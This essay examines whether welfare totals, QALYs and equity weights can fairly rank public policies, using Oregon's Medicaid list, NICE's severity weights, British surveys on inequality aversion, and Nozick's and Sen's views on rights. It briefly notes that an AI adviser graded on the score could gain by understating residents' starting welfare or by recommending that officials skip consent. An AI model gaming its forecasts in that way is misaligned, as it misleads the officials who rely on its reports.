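Another version of the complaint is that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Chappell and Meissner describe a consequentialist with two poisoned people in front of her and enough antidote for one. If she felt as indifferent about whom to save as someone choosing between a $20 bill and two tens, she would be making a serious mistake. They answer that a utilitarian can value each person separately and feel torn. She can weigh one person's good against another's without thinking that the gain cancels the loss. This seems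 right as an account of how a utilitarian should feel. But an official who sees only option C's net score of 840 can't tell that ten people lost a total of 50 points.

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting its broadcast of a football match that a great many people are enjoying. Most people think the station should help Jones however large the audience is. But if Jones's pain counts as a loss of 1,000 units and each viewer's lost pleasure as 0.01, continuing the broadcast produces more total welfare once there are more than 100,000 viewers.

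The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that we favour Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers, rather than because small pleasures cannot add up. He pointed to cases where the small benefits go to people who are badly off. Giving a million children with cancer five more years of life each is clearly better than giving one adult fifty more years, although the adult gains far more than any one child. Giving extra weight to the worse off explains both cases, but a large enough audience still outweighs Jones. If his pain counts a hundred times over, the match continues once the audience passes ten million.

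Chappell and Meissner suggest that the remaining discomfort is a mistake. People are bad at imagining large numbers and react much the same to a million viewers as to a billion, so their reactions are poor evidence about very large audiences. It is reasonable to distrust the intuition about a billion viewers for this reason. There is less reason to distrust it about option C, where 890 people gain and ten lose, because most people can picture a crowd of that size.

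### Oregon's list

The US state of Oregon tried ranking medical treatments by a formula of this kind. It wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the federal poverty line, and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. In 1989 the legislature set up a commission to rank treatments by importance, so the state could fund them from the top of the list down until the money ran out. The commission held public meetings and asked 1,001 residents how badly various symptoms would affect their health. It then ranked pairs of conditions and treatments by cost per unit of health gained.

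The 1990 draft ranked tooth capping above surgery for appendicitis. Some invented figures show how that can happen. A tooth cap costs $40 and yields 0.4 QALYs, or $100 per QALY. An appendectomy costs $6,000 and yields 40 QALYs, or $150 per QALY. The price of one appendectomy would pay for 150 caps, which yield 60 QALYs in total, so a commission that wants the most health for its money should fund the caps first. But without treatment, the patient with appendicitis may die, while the other 150 patients would each have a sore tooth.

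DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the formula's results clashed with every commissioner's judgement. Cheap and effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious illnesses. They say the commissioners' own judgement led to the formula being dropped, whereas *Priority setting in health care*, a comparison of eight countries, attributes the decision to a public outcry.

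DiPrete and Coffman conclude that a formula of this kind can measure the cost of treating a condition but not how important it is to treat it. That is not quite fair to the method, because health weights are meant to measure how bad a condition is. The list may just have been poor analysis. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the 1990 list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found a rank correlation of -0.08, which is almost no relationship. A defender of totals can therefore say that Oregon never really tried ranking by cost per QALY. But better data would not necessarily have put the appendectomy above the caps, since the caps still come first in the invented example, where every figure is accurate.

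The commission's replacement began by ranking 17 categories of care. Treatments that save someone from an acute fatal illness and restore full health came first, maternity care second, and treatments that achieve little or nothing last. Effectiveness and cost affected the order only within a category, and the commissioners then moved items by hand. Many minor benefits could no longer together push a life-saving operation down the list.

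In 2006 the commission replaced the 17 categories with nine and gave each a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care to 1 for inconsequential care. It combined this weight with ratings for suffering, effectiveness and other factors to score each treatment. It now used cost, which had dominated the first formula, only to break ties. The state's actuary estimated that funding only part of the list cut costs by only about 10%, because much of the expensive care ranked high.

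### Can we add up only serious claims?

Oregon's categories resemble what philosophers call limited aggregation. Its defenders, including Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve, want the number of people helped to matter without letting tooth caps outweigh a life. On their view, a person's claim counts only if it is comparable in seriousness to the strongest claim competing with it. Saving a thousand people from paralysis can outweigh saving one person from death, but sparing any number of people a headache cannot.

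This view is attractive because it does not go as far as Rawls's rule of looking only at the worst-off person. Chappell and Meissner point out that Rawls's rule, taken literally, ranks giving a lollipop to the most miserable person on Earth above preventing a pandemic that would leave that person unharmed.

Limited aggregation requires someone to decide which claims are comparable. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least half as large as the strongest one. Under option C, the ten residents would each lose 5 points and their neighbours would each gain 1. The neighbours' claims are too small to count, so the policy fails. Between A and B, the half-point gains under A are too small to count against the four-point gains under B, so B wins. If the cut-off is one tenth, all of these gains count, and both verdicts again match those of the plain sum.

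A more serious problem arises when officials make several comparisons in a row. Suppose they can protect only one of the following groups from a year-long loss of life satisfaction, and a claim still counts if it is at least half as strong as the strongest.

| People in the group | Loss for each person | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 81 | 0.5 | 40.5 |

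Under the rule, protecting the three is better than protecting the one, because 4 is half of 8 and their combined loss is larger. For the same reason, protecting the nine is better than protecting the three, the 27 better than the nine, and the 81 better than the 27. If "better than" is transitive, protecting the 81 must then be better than protecting the one. But half a point is far too small to count against 8, so the rule also puts the one before the 81, which makes the ranking circular. A stricter or looser cut-off changes only the number of steps in the circle.

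Limited aggregation can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. No rule that gives each option one fixed score can reproduce that ranking, because A would need a higher score than itself. Developers therefore could not train an adviser on limited aggregation simply by replacing one total with another.

Defenders can reply that the right choice depends on which options are available. If officials can protect any of the five groups, the strongest claim is the one person's 8 points. Only the three people with 4 points each have claims large enough to count against it, and together they outweigh it, so officials should protect the three. This view gives a definite answer, but adding an option can change that answer. If officials can protect only the three or the nine, they should protect the nine. If they can also protect the one person, they should switch to the three,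 even though they do not protect the one person either way. An official who wanted a particular recommendation could get it by adding an option that she expected the adviser to reject. The view also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions used in the theorem for welfarism.

Parfit gave another argument against ignoring small benefits. He considered the principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each, which seems to protect individuals. A year contains about half a million minutes. Suppose officials in a community of just over a million people face this choice once for each resident. If they follow the principle every time, everyone gains one year, but everyone would gain about two years if they always gave the extra minutes instead, so the principle leaves everyone worse off.

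Chappell and Meissner extend this to a single choice. They assume that giving everyone a minute is worth as much the first time as the millionth. On this assumption, if a million such choices do more good than the alternative, each one does too. An opponent can reject the assumption because the repeated choices give each resident two extra years, which is a serious benefit, while a single choice gives nobody more than a minute.

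Governments often face this kind of choice repeatedly. A department that rejected every small improvement to bus services because some rival project offered one person a large benefit could leave everyone worse off after twenty years. This argument gives much less support to option C, because nothing in the example later makes up for the ten residents' loss. The case for counting small gains is strong when the same people take turns winning and losing, but much weaker when the same few people keep losing.

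### Disabled people's years

QALYs also give different values to different people's lives. Suppose two patients will die this year without treatment and would live ten more years with it. One would live in full health and gains 10 QALYs. The other has a long-standing disability with a health weight of 0.6 and gains 6. If the treatment costs £300,000, a QALY costs £30,000 for the first patient and £50,000 for the second. Only the first figure falls within NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000.

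Like Ann, the disabled patient starts with worse health, so saving her counts for less. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy. NICE normally judges a treatment for a whole group of patients, so the effect appears mainly when the illness itself is disabling. NICE's severity weights can also offset some of it. An AI allocator that scored patients one at a time could apply the discount to each disabled person separately.

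Few people seem to want this result. In person trade-off surveys, the public values saving the lives of healthy people and of people with paraplegia nearly equally.

Defenders of the QALY reasonably reply that the weight that lowers the value of the disabled patient's extra years also makes treating her disability count as a benefit. A cure that raised her weight from 0.6 to 1 for ten years would add 4 QALYs. If officials set her weight at 1 so that her life counted in full, the cure would add none, and the health service would have no reason to pay for it.

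Officials could count every added year as a full year and use health weights only for improvements in years the patient would have had anyway. That would treat the two dying patients alike. But two drugs that each gave the disabled patient ten more years would then both score 10, even if one left her in constant pain. She would obviously want the other. Under every version of the measure, disabled patients lose something they have reason to care about.

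US law limits the use of the discount on added years. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute from using cost per QALY as a threshold for recommending care. It also bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, from using such a threshold to decide on coverage or payment. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but officials may not use research in a way that treats extending the life of a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person as worth less than extending anyone else's.

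In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services added a rule for organisations that receive its money, including hospitals and state Medicaid programmes. It forbids them to deny or limit care by using a measure that discounts added life because of disability. Researchers may still calculate QALYs under these provisions, but an adviser graded on QALYs could recommend something that an American agency may not lawfully do.

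Oregon ran into an earlier version of the same dispute. The federal government rejected its plan in 1992, and federal lawyers saw a conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the lawyers feared that residents who rated symptoms in the telephone survey had brought in prejudices against disabled people. The commission had to discard the survey, and the only objective factors it could use were whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commissioners denied that their method was biased but complied. They then relied more on their collective judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check for prejudice than a published set of weights.

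On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed a new formula for calculating England's quality-of-life weights, the EQ-5D-5L value set, replacing one from the 1990s (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). Before the change, NICE's *Modular update* (2026) assessed the effects on equality, drawing on a study that recalculated 39 past decisions about medicines.

All 17 decisions on cancer medicines and 7 of the 11 on other medicines that lengthen life became more favourable, meaning that a QALY cost less. All 11 decisions on medicines that improve life without lengthening it became less favourable, and NICE reports that their cost per QALY rose by 59% on average. At that rate, a medicine that cost £25,000 per QALY under the old formula would cost £39,750 under the new one, which is outside the normal range.

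One would expect this pattern if the new formula gives many states of illness higher weights. If a condition's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a treatment that adds ten years of life with the condition gains 7 QALYs instead of 5, while a treatment that removes the condition for ten years without extending life gains 3 instead of 5. Higher weights therefore reduce the discount on disabled people's added years, which the American laws address, but make it harder to justify treatments that relieve their symptoms.

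NICE says the people who may lose out include those with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis. It accepts that the change could be indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage. It considers the risk justified because the new formula reflects what the public values today, measures benefits more accurately and applies to every condition alike. It also points out that some disabled people gain, since the law counts cancer as a disability.

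Accuracy is a better defence than consistency, which is weak here because the complaint is about what happens when officials apply one formula to everybody. If the old weights overstated how bad these conditions are, they also overstated the benefit of treating them. But the new formula more accurately reflects how bad the general public thinks these conditions are, and a patient with multiple sclerosis may see hers differently. Lamb, writing for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, warns that patients could lose access to some medicines, and wants further safeguards if that happens. The association's members sell those medicines, but its own review of 71 appraisals found the same split between treatments that lengthen life and those that only improve it.

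NICE plans to brief its committees on who might lose. The committees can accept evidence from other questionnaires when EQ-5D misses important effects of a condition, and they can approve a treatment at a higher cost per QALY if it reduces health inequalities. An adviser graded only on QALYs would score lower for recommending such an exception.

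## Can weights make a total fair?

A developer who wants an adviser to favour people at 3 over people at 8 can keep the single score and make a gain count for more when it goes to someone worse off. The multiplier applied to the gain is called an equity weight. A crude version doubles the gains of the worst-off people, but economists usually use a formula to set everyone's weights at once.

### Adding up square roots

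The method applies a concave function to each person's welfare level and adds up the results. The function rises with welfare, but more and more slowly. If it is the square root, for example, going from 3 to 4 adds 0.27 to the total, while going from 8 to 9 adds 0.17. This reflects prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

Prioritarians do not value equality for its own sake. In their sum, each person's term depends only on her own level of welfare. If officials lowered the 900 people at level 8 to level 3, the region would be perfectly equal, but its total would fall sharply under every prioritarian formula.

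The economist Anthony Atkinson made one family of these functions standard in work on income inequality in 1970. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, apply it to life satisfaction. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, social welfare *S* is

*S* = (*U*₁^(1−α) + *U*₂^(1−α) + … + *U*ₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

where *U*₁ is the first person's welfare, *U*₂ the second's, and so on. The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. A small gain for someone at level *U* counts in proportion to *U*^(−α), so a higher α tilts the score further towards people at the bottom. At α = 0 every gain counts the same, which is the plain sum. At α = 0.5 the formula adds up square roots, and at α = 2 it adds up −1/*U*. (At α = 1 it would divide by zero, so economists use logarithms there.) As α grows without limit, only the worst-off person's level matters, which is Rawls's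 rule.

The table gives the change in the score under three settings. Each column has its own units, so only the order within a column is meaningful. Option D is missing because comparing populations of different sizes requires further assumptions.

| Option | Plain sum (α = 0) | Square roots (α = 0.5) | −1/*U* (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 | 78.3 | 6.6 |
| B | 400 | 91.4 | 19.0 |
| C | 840 | 141.7 | 10.3 |

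With square roots, option B overtakes A, but C, the eviction, still ranks first. With −1/*U*, B ranks first. Under the plain sum, five neighbours' gains cancel one evicted resident's loss. With square roots it takes between six and seven neighbours, and with −1/*U* it takes 15. Under option C, 89 neighbours gain for each person evicted, so it easily beats doing nothing under all three formulas.

| α | Order, best first |
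|---|---|
| 0 to 0.22 | C, A, B, do nothing |
| 0.22 to 1.17 | C, B, A, do nothing |
| 1.17 to 3.4 | B, C, A, do nothing |
| 3.4 to 4.5 | B, A, C, do nothing |
| above 4.5 | B, A, do nothing, C |

A developer could therefore block the eviction by setting α above 4.5, but that would distort ordinary decisions. At 4.5, lifting one person from 3 to 4 counts as much as lifting 58 people from 8 to 9. The block would also be unreliable. At α = 5, option C fails when 890 neighbours gain and passes when 1,320 do, although the same ten people lose their homes in both cases.

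High values of α also cause problems at the bottom of the scale. At α = 2, a person at 0 contributes minus infinity to the total, so raising her even slightly outweighs anything officials could do for everyone else. About 3% of the people in Layard and Oparina's survey put themselves at 0. An analyst can avoid the problem by renumbering the scale to run from 1 to 11, but that changes the weights. A small gain for someone at 3 on the original scale counts about seven times as much as the same gain for someone at 8. After renumbering, those two people are at 4 and 9, and the ratio falls to about five.

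Prioritarians also have to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose each person in a region can either have a welfare level of 5.8 for certain or toss her own coin for 9 or 3. The toss gives her 6 on average, so if average welfare is the right guide to what is good for her, the toss is the better prospect for everyone. But the weighted score, which is the average square root, is lower with the toss (2.37) than without it (2.41). Choosing by that score therefore violates Harsanyi's third premise, that what is better for everyone is better for society. A prioritarian can coherently reject the prospect that is better for everyone, on the grounds that about half the region will end up at 3 and their claims will then deserve extra weight, whatever odds they once faced.

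### Weights in official use

Governments that use weights mostly apply them to money. In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, revised Circular A-4, its guide to regulatory analysis. Under the revision, agencies could multiply each income group's benefits and costs by a weight. To calculate the weight, they would divide the group's median income by the national median and raise the result to the power −1.4. If the national median is $80,000, a dollar for a household on $40,000 counts as $2.64, and a dollar for one on $160,000 counts as 38 cents. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's *Green Book* offered the same kind of weight, with 1.3 in place of 1.4.

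Income weights look like prioritarian weights with a high α, but they correct for the fact that an extra pound adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. In *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank, argues that a weighted dollar stands for the same amount of welfare whoever receives it. That welfare is still added up without weights. Life-satisfaction points need no such correction, so an adviser that used only income weights would still rank option A above option B.

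The American weights did not last long. Agencies had to use the new circular for proposed rules from 1 March 2024 (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*). On 31 January 2025 President Trump told OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*), which OMB did on 12 February. In April OMB's director withdrew a companion circular on federal programmes that carried the same weights (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The 2003 guide was still in force a year later, and the White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to June 2026, has nothing newer on Circular A-4.

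Some of the opposition came from economists. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) reprints the comments he made as one of eight reviewers of the draft. He objected that a weighted total merges two questions: whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and who receives those benefits. He wanted agencies to report the unweighted result first and leave the weighing to elected decision-makers. Officials can sensibly follow this advice, but a developer who trains an AI on one number cannot.

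Cordes also pointed out that an analyst has to know a lot before she can apply a weight. A rule that forces companies to cut carbon emissions may cost their owners money, lower their workers' wages, or raise their customers' bills. The weighted cost depends on which of these happens.

Another common objection is that giving poorer households cash would often help them at lower cost. If benefits to a household on half the median income get a weight of 2.64, an agency could justify spending $100 of median households' money on flood defences worth $40 to that household. The poorer household would rather have $60 in cash, which would also save the others $40. The objection is much weaker against weights on life satisfaction, because officials cannot transfer life satisfaction from one person to another.

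NICE weights health rather than money. Since February 2022 it has compared the QALYs that patients can expect under current care with those that similar people without the disease can expect. It measures the shortfall both as a number of QALYs and as a proportion, and if the two measures give different weights, the patient group gets the higher one. *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*, from the Office of Health Economics, sets out the cut-offs for each weight.

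| Share of future QALYs lost | Number of future QALYs lost | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Under 85% | Under 12 | 1 |
| 85% to 95% | 12 to 18 | 1.2 |
| Over 95% | Over 18 | 1.7 |

Helen, the invented patient with a long-term illness, can expect 1.83 QALYs without the new treatment. Suppose a healthy woman of her age could expect 15. Helen has lost 13.17 QALYs, or 88%, and gets a weight of 1.2 whether the loss is measured by number or by share. Her gain of 3.02 QALYs then counts as 3.62, which lowers the cost per QALY from about £19,900 to £16,600. The two measures favour different people. A young adult who loses 19 of 24 expected QALYs gets a weight of 1.7 for the number lost, although the share lost is only 79%. An 80-year-old who loses 4.8 of 5 gets 1.7 for the share.

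Unlike a concave function, this scheme changes the weight in steps. Patients who lose 84% of their future health may get no extra weight, while at 95% a tiny increase in the forecast loss raises the value of a treatment by more than 40%. A drug that costs £50,000 per QALY is far too expensive at a weight of 1, but at 1.7 it costs about £29,400 per weighted QALY, which is within NICE's range.

NICE used to give extra weight to treatments at the end of life. According to researchers at the University of Sheffield, it chose the new weights and cut-offs to keep the average weight per decision about the same. It did not take the numbers from an ethical theory or a survey. The caution is reasonable, because if more treatments qualified for a high weight, the health service would pay more for them out of a fixed budget and other patients would go without. A paper for NICE's *Board meeting* of September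 2024 reported that the average had held steady, and said there would be an investigation if it fell below 1.10 for two quarters running. The weights are still in use. *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) explains how to apply them, and an update appeared in September 2026.

Keeping the old average controls the cost of the policy. It does not show that 1.7 is the right weight for a dying patient, since the old rule might have been too generous or not generous enough.

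### Asking the public

If α is a value judgement, one democratic way to choose it is to ask people what it should be. Two surveys in Britain did this for life satisfaction in 2025, using different methods, and got very different results.

The first came from a team at Cardiff University, in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025), which *Social Indicators Research* published in 2026. The team recruited 300 people to match the UK population by age, sex and party support, and analysed the responses of 297. Respondents read about five invented people, whose jobs, friendships and fitness ranged from wonderful to bleak, and rated how satisfied each would be. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

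Respondents then chose between two policies as if they were policymakers. The first would give everybody the same life, for example the one rated 6. The second would give some people the life rated 8 and the rest the life rated 4. The policy would affect the respondents too, but they did not know whether they would win or lose. The chance of the worse life began at one in two. Each time respondents refused the second policy, that chance was lowered, to one in five, one in ten, one in a hundred and so on, down to one in a million, until they accepted.

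The odds at which someone switches from refusing a gamble to accepting it show how heavily she weighs a loss. If she refuses when one person in five would lose and accepts when one in ten would, the researchers estimate that she is indifferent at about one in seven. At those odds six people gain for each one who loses, so she must weigh the loss about six times as heavily as the gain. The median weight was also about six in each of the three policy gambles that did not involve death. When respondents faced similar gambles about their own medical treatment, the median was only about two.

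When gambles that involved death were excluded, 87% of respondents were averse to inequality between people, and 73% were more cautious on society's behalf than on their own. Neither tendency was detectably linked to politics. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Harsanyi's imaginary observer, who is supposed to judge society as she would judge her own prospects. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious for others because they are unsure what others would want.

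The researchers used the answers to recalculate the UK's average life satisfaction of 7.45. They calculated the level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual spread, an idea that also goes back to Atkinson. In the invented region, where the average is 7.50, this level is 7.39 with square roots and 6.86 with −1/*U*. For the UK, they found between 5.69 and 6.99, depending on whether they used the policy gambles or the personal ones, and the median or the mean respondent. By the lowest figure, a typical respondent would accept an average nearly 1.8 points lower to make everyone equal.

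Much of that gap may come from how people handle small probabilities. Psychologists find that people treat rare events as likelier than they are, and a respondent who does so will refuse a gamble she would accept if she weighed the odds correctly. Cooper and colleagues reran the calculation with a standard correction, under which a chance of one in a million feels like one in 500. The averages rose to between 6.71 and 7.15. With the most extreme correction they tried, none was below 7.09. The corrections are guesswork at these odds, because the experiment behind them tested no probability below one in a hundred. They don't overturn the finding that most people dislike inequality, but the strength of that dislike is very uncertain.

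Layard and Oparina used a survey question that didn't involve gambles. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 2,068 adults how important it is to raise somebody by one point from various starting levels, with the step from 2 to 3 set at 100. The median answer was 83 for the step from 3 to 4, and it fell steadily to 50 for the step from 8 to 9 and 49 for the last step. The best-fitting α was 0.48, close to the value that corresponds to adding up square roots.

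These medians are enough to score the four policies without a formula. Each person whom option B lifts from 3 to 7 counts for 304, the sum of the four steps, so B scores 30,400. Option A scores 22,500, assuming half a step counts half as much as a whole one. Option C scores highest, at 40,860 after subtracting the evicted residents' losses, so an adviser trained on the public's stated weights would recommend the evictions.

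An adviser trained on the Cardiff answers would rank option B first. Layard and Oparina compare the two surveys by setting the value of moving someone from 2 to 4 at 100. Moving someone from 8 to 10 is then worth a little over 50 in their own data, but between 2 and 13 in the Cardiff data, depending on how one combines the respondents. Fitting the same formula to the Cardiff figures gives an α of roughly 1.8 to 3.3, and B comes first throughout that range. B ranks above A with either survey's weights, but above C only with the Cardiff weights.

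Research on income inequality shows a similar gap. When researchers ask whether to take money from a richer person and give part of it to a poorer one, α usually comes out between 0.1 and 0.5. When they ask people to choose between whole societies, it ranges from 1 to above 3. So α seems to depend at least as much on how the question is asked as on who answers it, and nobody has shown which method gets closer to what people would think after reflection.

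Layard and Oparina's overall α probably understates the public's aversion to inequality. A fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and α for that group was −0.10, which implies a slight preference for inequality. Many who struggled gave every step the same value. Among people who found the questions completely clear, α was 0.61. However, the overall figure would have to roughly double before option B overtook option C.

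The answer also depends on how well the respondents' own lives are going. People who rated their lives at 7 had an α of 0.53, those at 8 had 0.32, and those at 10 had 0.14, which is low enough to put option A back ahead of option B. In the invented region, nine in ten residents are at 8, so a local poll would let the people who stand to gain from A and C largely decide how much the other 100 count.

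For health, the public's answers match the official top weight more closely, but not the official cut-offs. OHE asked 990 people in England and Wales to compare groups of patients. If helping 10 severely ill patients seems as good as giving the same gain to 17 mildly ill ones, the implied weight is 1.7. The implied weight rose quickly with severity and levelled off at about 1.7, the same as NICE's highest weight. But it reached that level once patients had lost around 65% of their future health, while NICE applies its highest weight only from 95%. Respondents thought an illness was "severe" from a loss of about 50%, compared with NICE's 85%.

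The pharmaceutical industry's trade association, the ABPI, paid for the study, and its members would sell more medicines if NICE adopted the public's cut-offs, so an independent repeat would be useful. NICE has promised one. In September 2024 its board left the weights unchanged and recommitted to research on public preferences, but the ABPI complained in *UK missing opportunity to unlock medicines for severe conditions* that the results were more than two years away. The OHE result also leaves out what other patients would lose if the cut-offs fell.

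The plain sum also uses a value of α, zero, so leaving out weights because the surveys disagree doesn't make an official score less subjective. Zero fits neither survey's typical answer and has the least public support of any setting. A developer can at least fix a range of values for α before she sees any options, and check which recommendations hold throughout it. If she picked α afterwards, she could get almost any order she liked from the second table above.

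Weights also change the incentives to misreport. Cooper and colleagues warn that people might understate their own wellbeing to influence policy, and a score that favours low starting points gives them more reason to do so. An AI adviser that supplied its own forecasts would score higher by understating starting levels as well as by overstating gains. If it put the 100 people at 2 instead of 3 and still forecast a gain of four points, option B's square-root score would rise from 91.4 to 103.5.

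### How a loss came about

All these formulas are still welfarist, so the ten residents' loss under option C scores the same whether officials evict them or they volunteer to leave. Raising α makes the loss count for more in both cases.

Members of the public do make such distinctions. *Why Object to Inequalities in Health and Well Being* reports on online discussions with 53 people and telephone interviews with 15 more about life on an imaginary island. Participants' views depended on what had caused an inequality, and most would not accept differences in health that came from differences in money. Some preferred an equal outcome even when the unequal one was better for someone and worse for nobody. No value of α can represent either attitude, because the first depends on more than welfare levels and the second treats a gain for one person as making the overall outcome worse.

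A separate penalty for evictions could reflect how the loss came about, but it would not be an equity weight. Cooper and colleagues, who want governments to replace average life satisfaction with a weighted measure, accept that their survey covers outcomes, not how they are reached. They write that human rights hold regardless of any such calculation, and that an AI system using their figures should work only under human supervision, perhaps permanently.

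## Would maximising a total override rights and consent?

Under option C, officials evict ten people. The gains of 50 neighbours cancel the ten people's losses, so if 51 neighbours gain, the eviction scores higher than leaving everybody alone. Option C beats option A, which scores 450, if at least 501 neighbours gain, and 890 do. The calculation doesn't include whether the ten deserve to lose their homes or whether anyone has asked for their consent.

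Asking permission tends to lower the score. If officials spent a month negotiating with the ten, and the project's benefits for the year shrank in proportion, option C would lose about 70 of its 840 points even if everyone agreed. Training an adviser on the total would therefore reward it for recommending that officials skip the negotiation.

### Imposed, accepted and accidental losses

A life-satisfaction score gives an eviction, a voluntary move and a flood the same rating if they leave people with the same levels of satisfaction. Better measures of welfare do not solve this. Qizilbash (2021), in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, adapts an example of Sen's about life expectancy. Women tend to live longer than men when both get equal treatment. Suppose a woman can then expect 77 years and a man 71. If the government discriminates against women, both can expect 74. Both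 states total 148 years, so a plain sum ranks them as equal. Equity weights make the ranking worse, because any formula that favours an equal spread ranks the discriminatory state higher. Sen thinks non-discrimination should normally take priority.

### Rights as constraints

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known theory of rights that a larger total cannot outweigh. Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than as goals themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the difference with a killer who is about to murder three people. A bystander can stop him only by killing an innocent fourth person. If the bystander's goal were to minimise murders, he should kill the fourth person. Under a side constraint he may not, even though three people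 will die.

Philosophers often test the idea with the transplant case. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and a healthy visitor whose organs would suit them all. If the visitor would lose 40 QALYs and each patient would gain 30, killing him would produce a net gain of 110. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. NICE's severity weights would strengthen the case for killing him, because the five patients are much sicker.

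Nozick bases his constraints on the separateness of persons, which Rawls also used against utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a utilitarian can grant that people are separate and still say it makes sense to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, within one life or across several. Nozick's argument also has a gap. If one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss, the five patients' gains give the surgeon no reason to kill the visitor. But showing that killing him would wrong him takes a further argument, and the encyclopedia finds Nozick's material on this suggestive but not compelling.

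Nozick's constraints are also very strict. They allow only a minimal state, which does not even impose taxes, though he leaves open whether they hold when respecting them would lead to a catastrophe. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), the philosopher Richard Arneson accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Most people who would stop the surgeon would accept taxing the visitor. They can hold that governments may not kill people or throw them out of their homes for a modest public benefit, and still reject the rest of Nozick's list.

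### Rights as goals

Sen wanted to take rights seriously without giving up the idea that choices should be judged by their results. In a 1982 article he imagines Ali, a London shopkeeper whom a racist gang plans to beat up. Ali's friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into the office of Charles, who knows where Ali has gone. If the gang is large and would enjoy the beating enough, total utility could be higher if it happens. Nozick's constraints forbid the beating, but also the break-in. Sen thinks Donna should break in, because the violation of Ali's rights would be far worse than the violation of Charles's.

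Sen called this approach a goal-rights system. Whether people's rights are respected is part of what makes an outcome better or worse, so preventing a violation is a goal to weigh against others. This approach requires a fuller description of outcomes than utilitarians use. Qizilbash explains Sen's distinction between a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, and a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the actions and processes that led to it. A candidate cares about the comprehensive outcome if she wants to win an election fairly. When outcomes are described comprehensively, ten people at a welfare level of 3 after an eviction are in a different state from ten people at the same level after a flood.

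A goal-rights system and a side constraint can both rule out option C. They give different answers if a landlord is about to evict twenty other people illegally and officials can stop him only by evicting the ten. A side constraint forbids evicting the ten, but a goal-rights system may require it, since ten violations are better than twenty. The goal-rights view gives the more believable answer about Donna but the less believable one about the bystander, who would have to kill an innocent woman. Sen's view therefore counts rights in the total but doesn't guarantee that any particular person's rights will be respected.

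### Compensation and consent

Economists have a test for policies that hurt some people, versions of which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay any compensation.

Suppose each of the 890 neighbours would pay up to £1,000 for the project, which makes £890,000, and each of the ten residents would willingly leave for £60,000, or £600,000 in all. The neighbours could pay the residents and keep £290,000, so the project passes. It passes however officials go about it:

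| What officials do | Passes Kaldor-Hicks? | Losers compensated? | Losers consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evict the ten and pay nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Evict the ten and pay each £60,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Offer each £60,000 and build only if all accept | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A resident who loses her home once and never gets a payment is worse off, even if defenders of the test are right that governments can correct unfair results through the tax system and that most people win more than they lose over many projects.

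The test also differs from a welfare total because it measures gains and losses in money. A tenant with no savings might accept £5,000 to leave, while a wealthy owner who is no more attached to her house might insist on £500,000. Officials who follow the test will therefore find it cheaper to evict poor people. A total in WELLBYs avoids this bias, since it counts the two residents' unhappiness equally.

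Even full payment is not the same as consent. In law, a property rule forbids taking something without the owner's agreement, while a liability rule allows it as long as the taker pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that Nozick wavered between the two. In one chapter he lets people cross others' boundaries without permission if they fully compensate them, yet he also writes that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means". The version of option C in which the ten residents end the year at 8.1 compensates them without their agreement, so it satisfies a liability rule but breaks a property rule.

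Requiring consent for everything could block many useful projects. If a railway crosses 500 plots and each owner is 99% likely to accept a fair offer, the chance that all of them accept is less than 1%. Most countries therefore allow compulsory purchase of land with compensation. Hardly anyone would accept compulsory purchase of kidneys. Whether compensation is enough depends on what the government takes, and total welfare doesn't record that.

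### The value of a prevented birth

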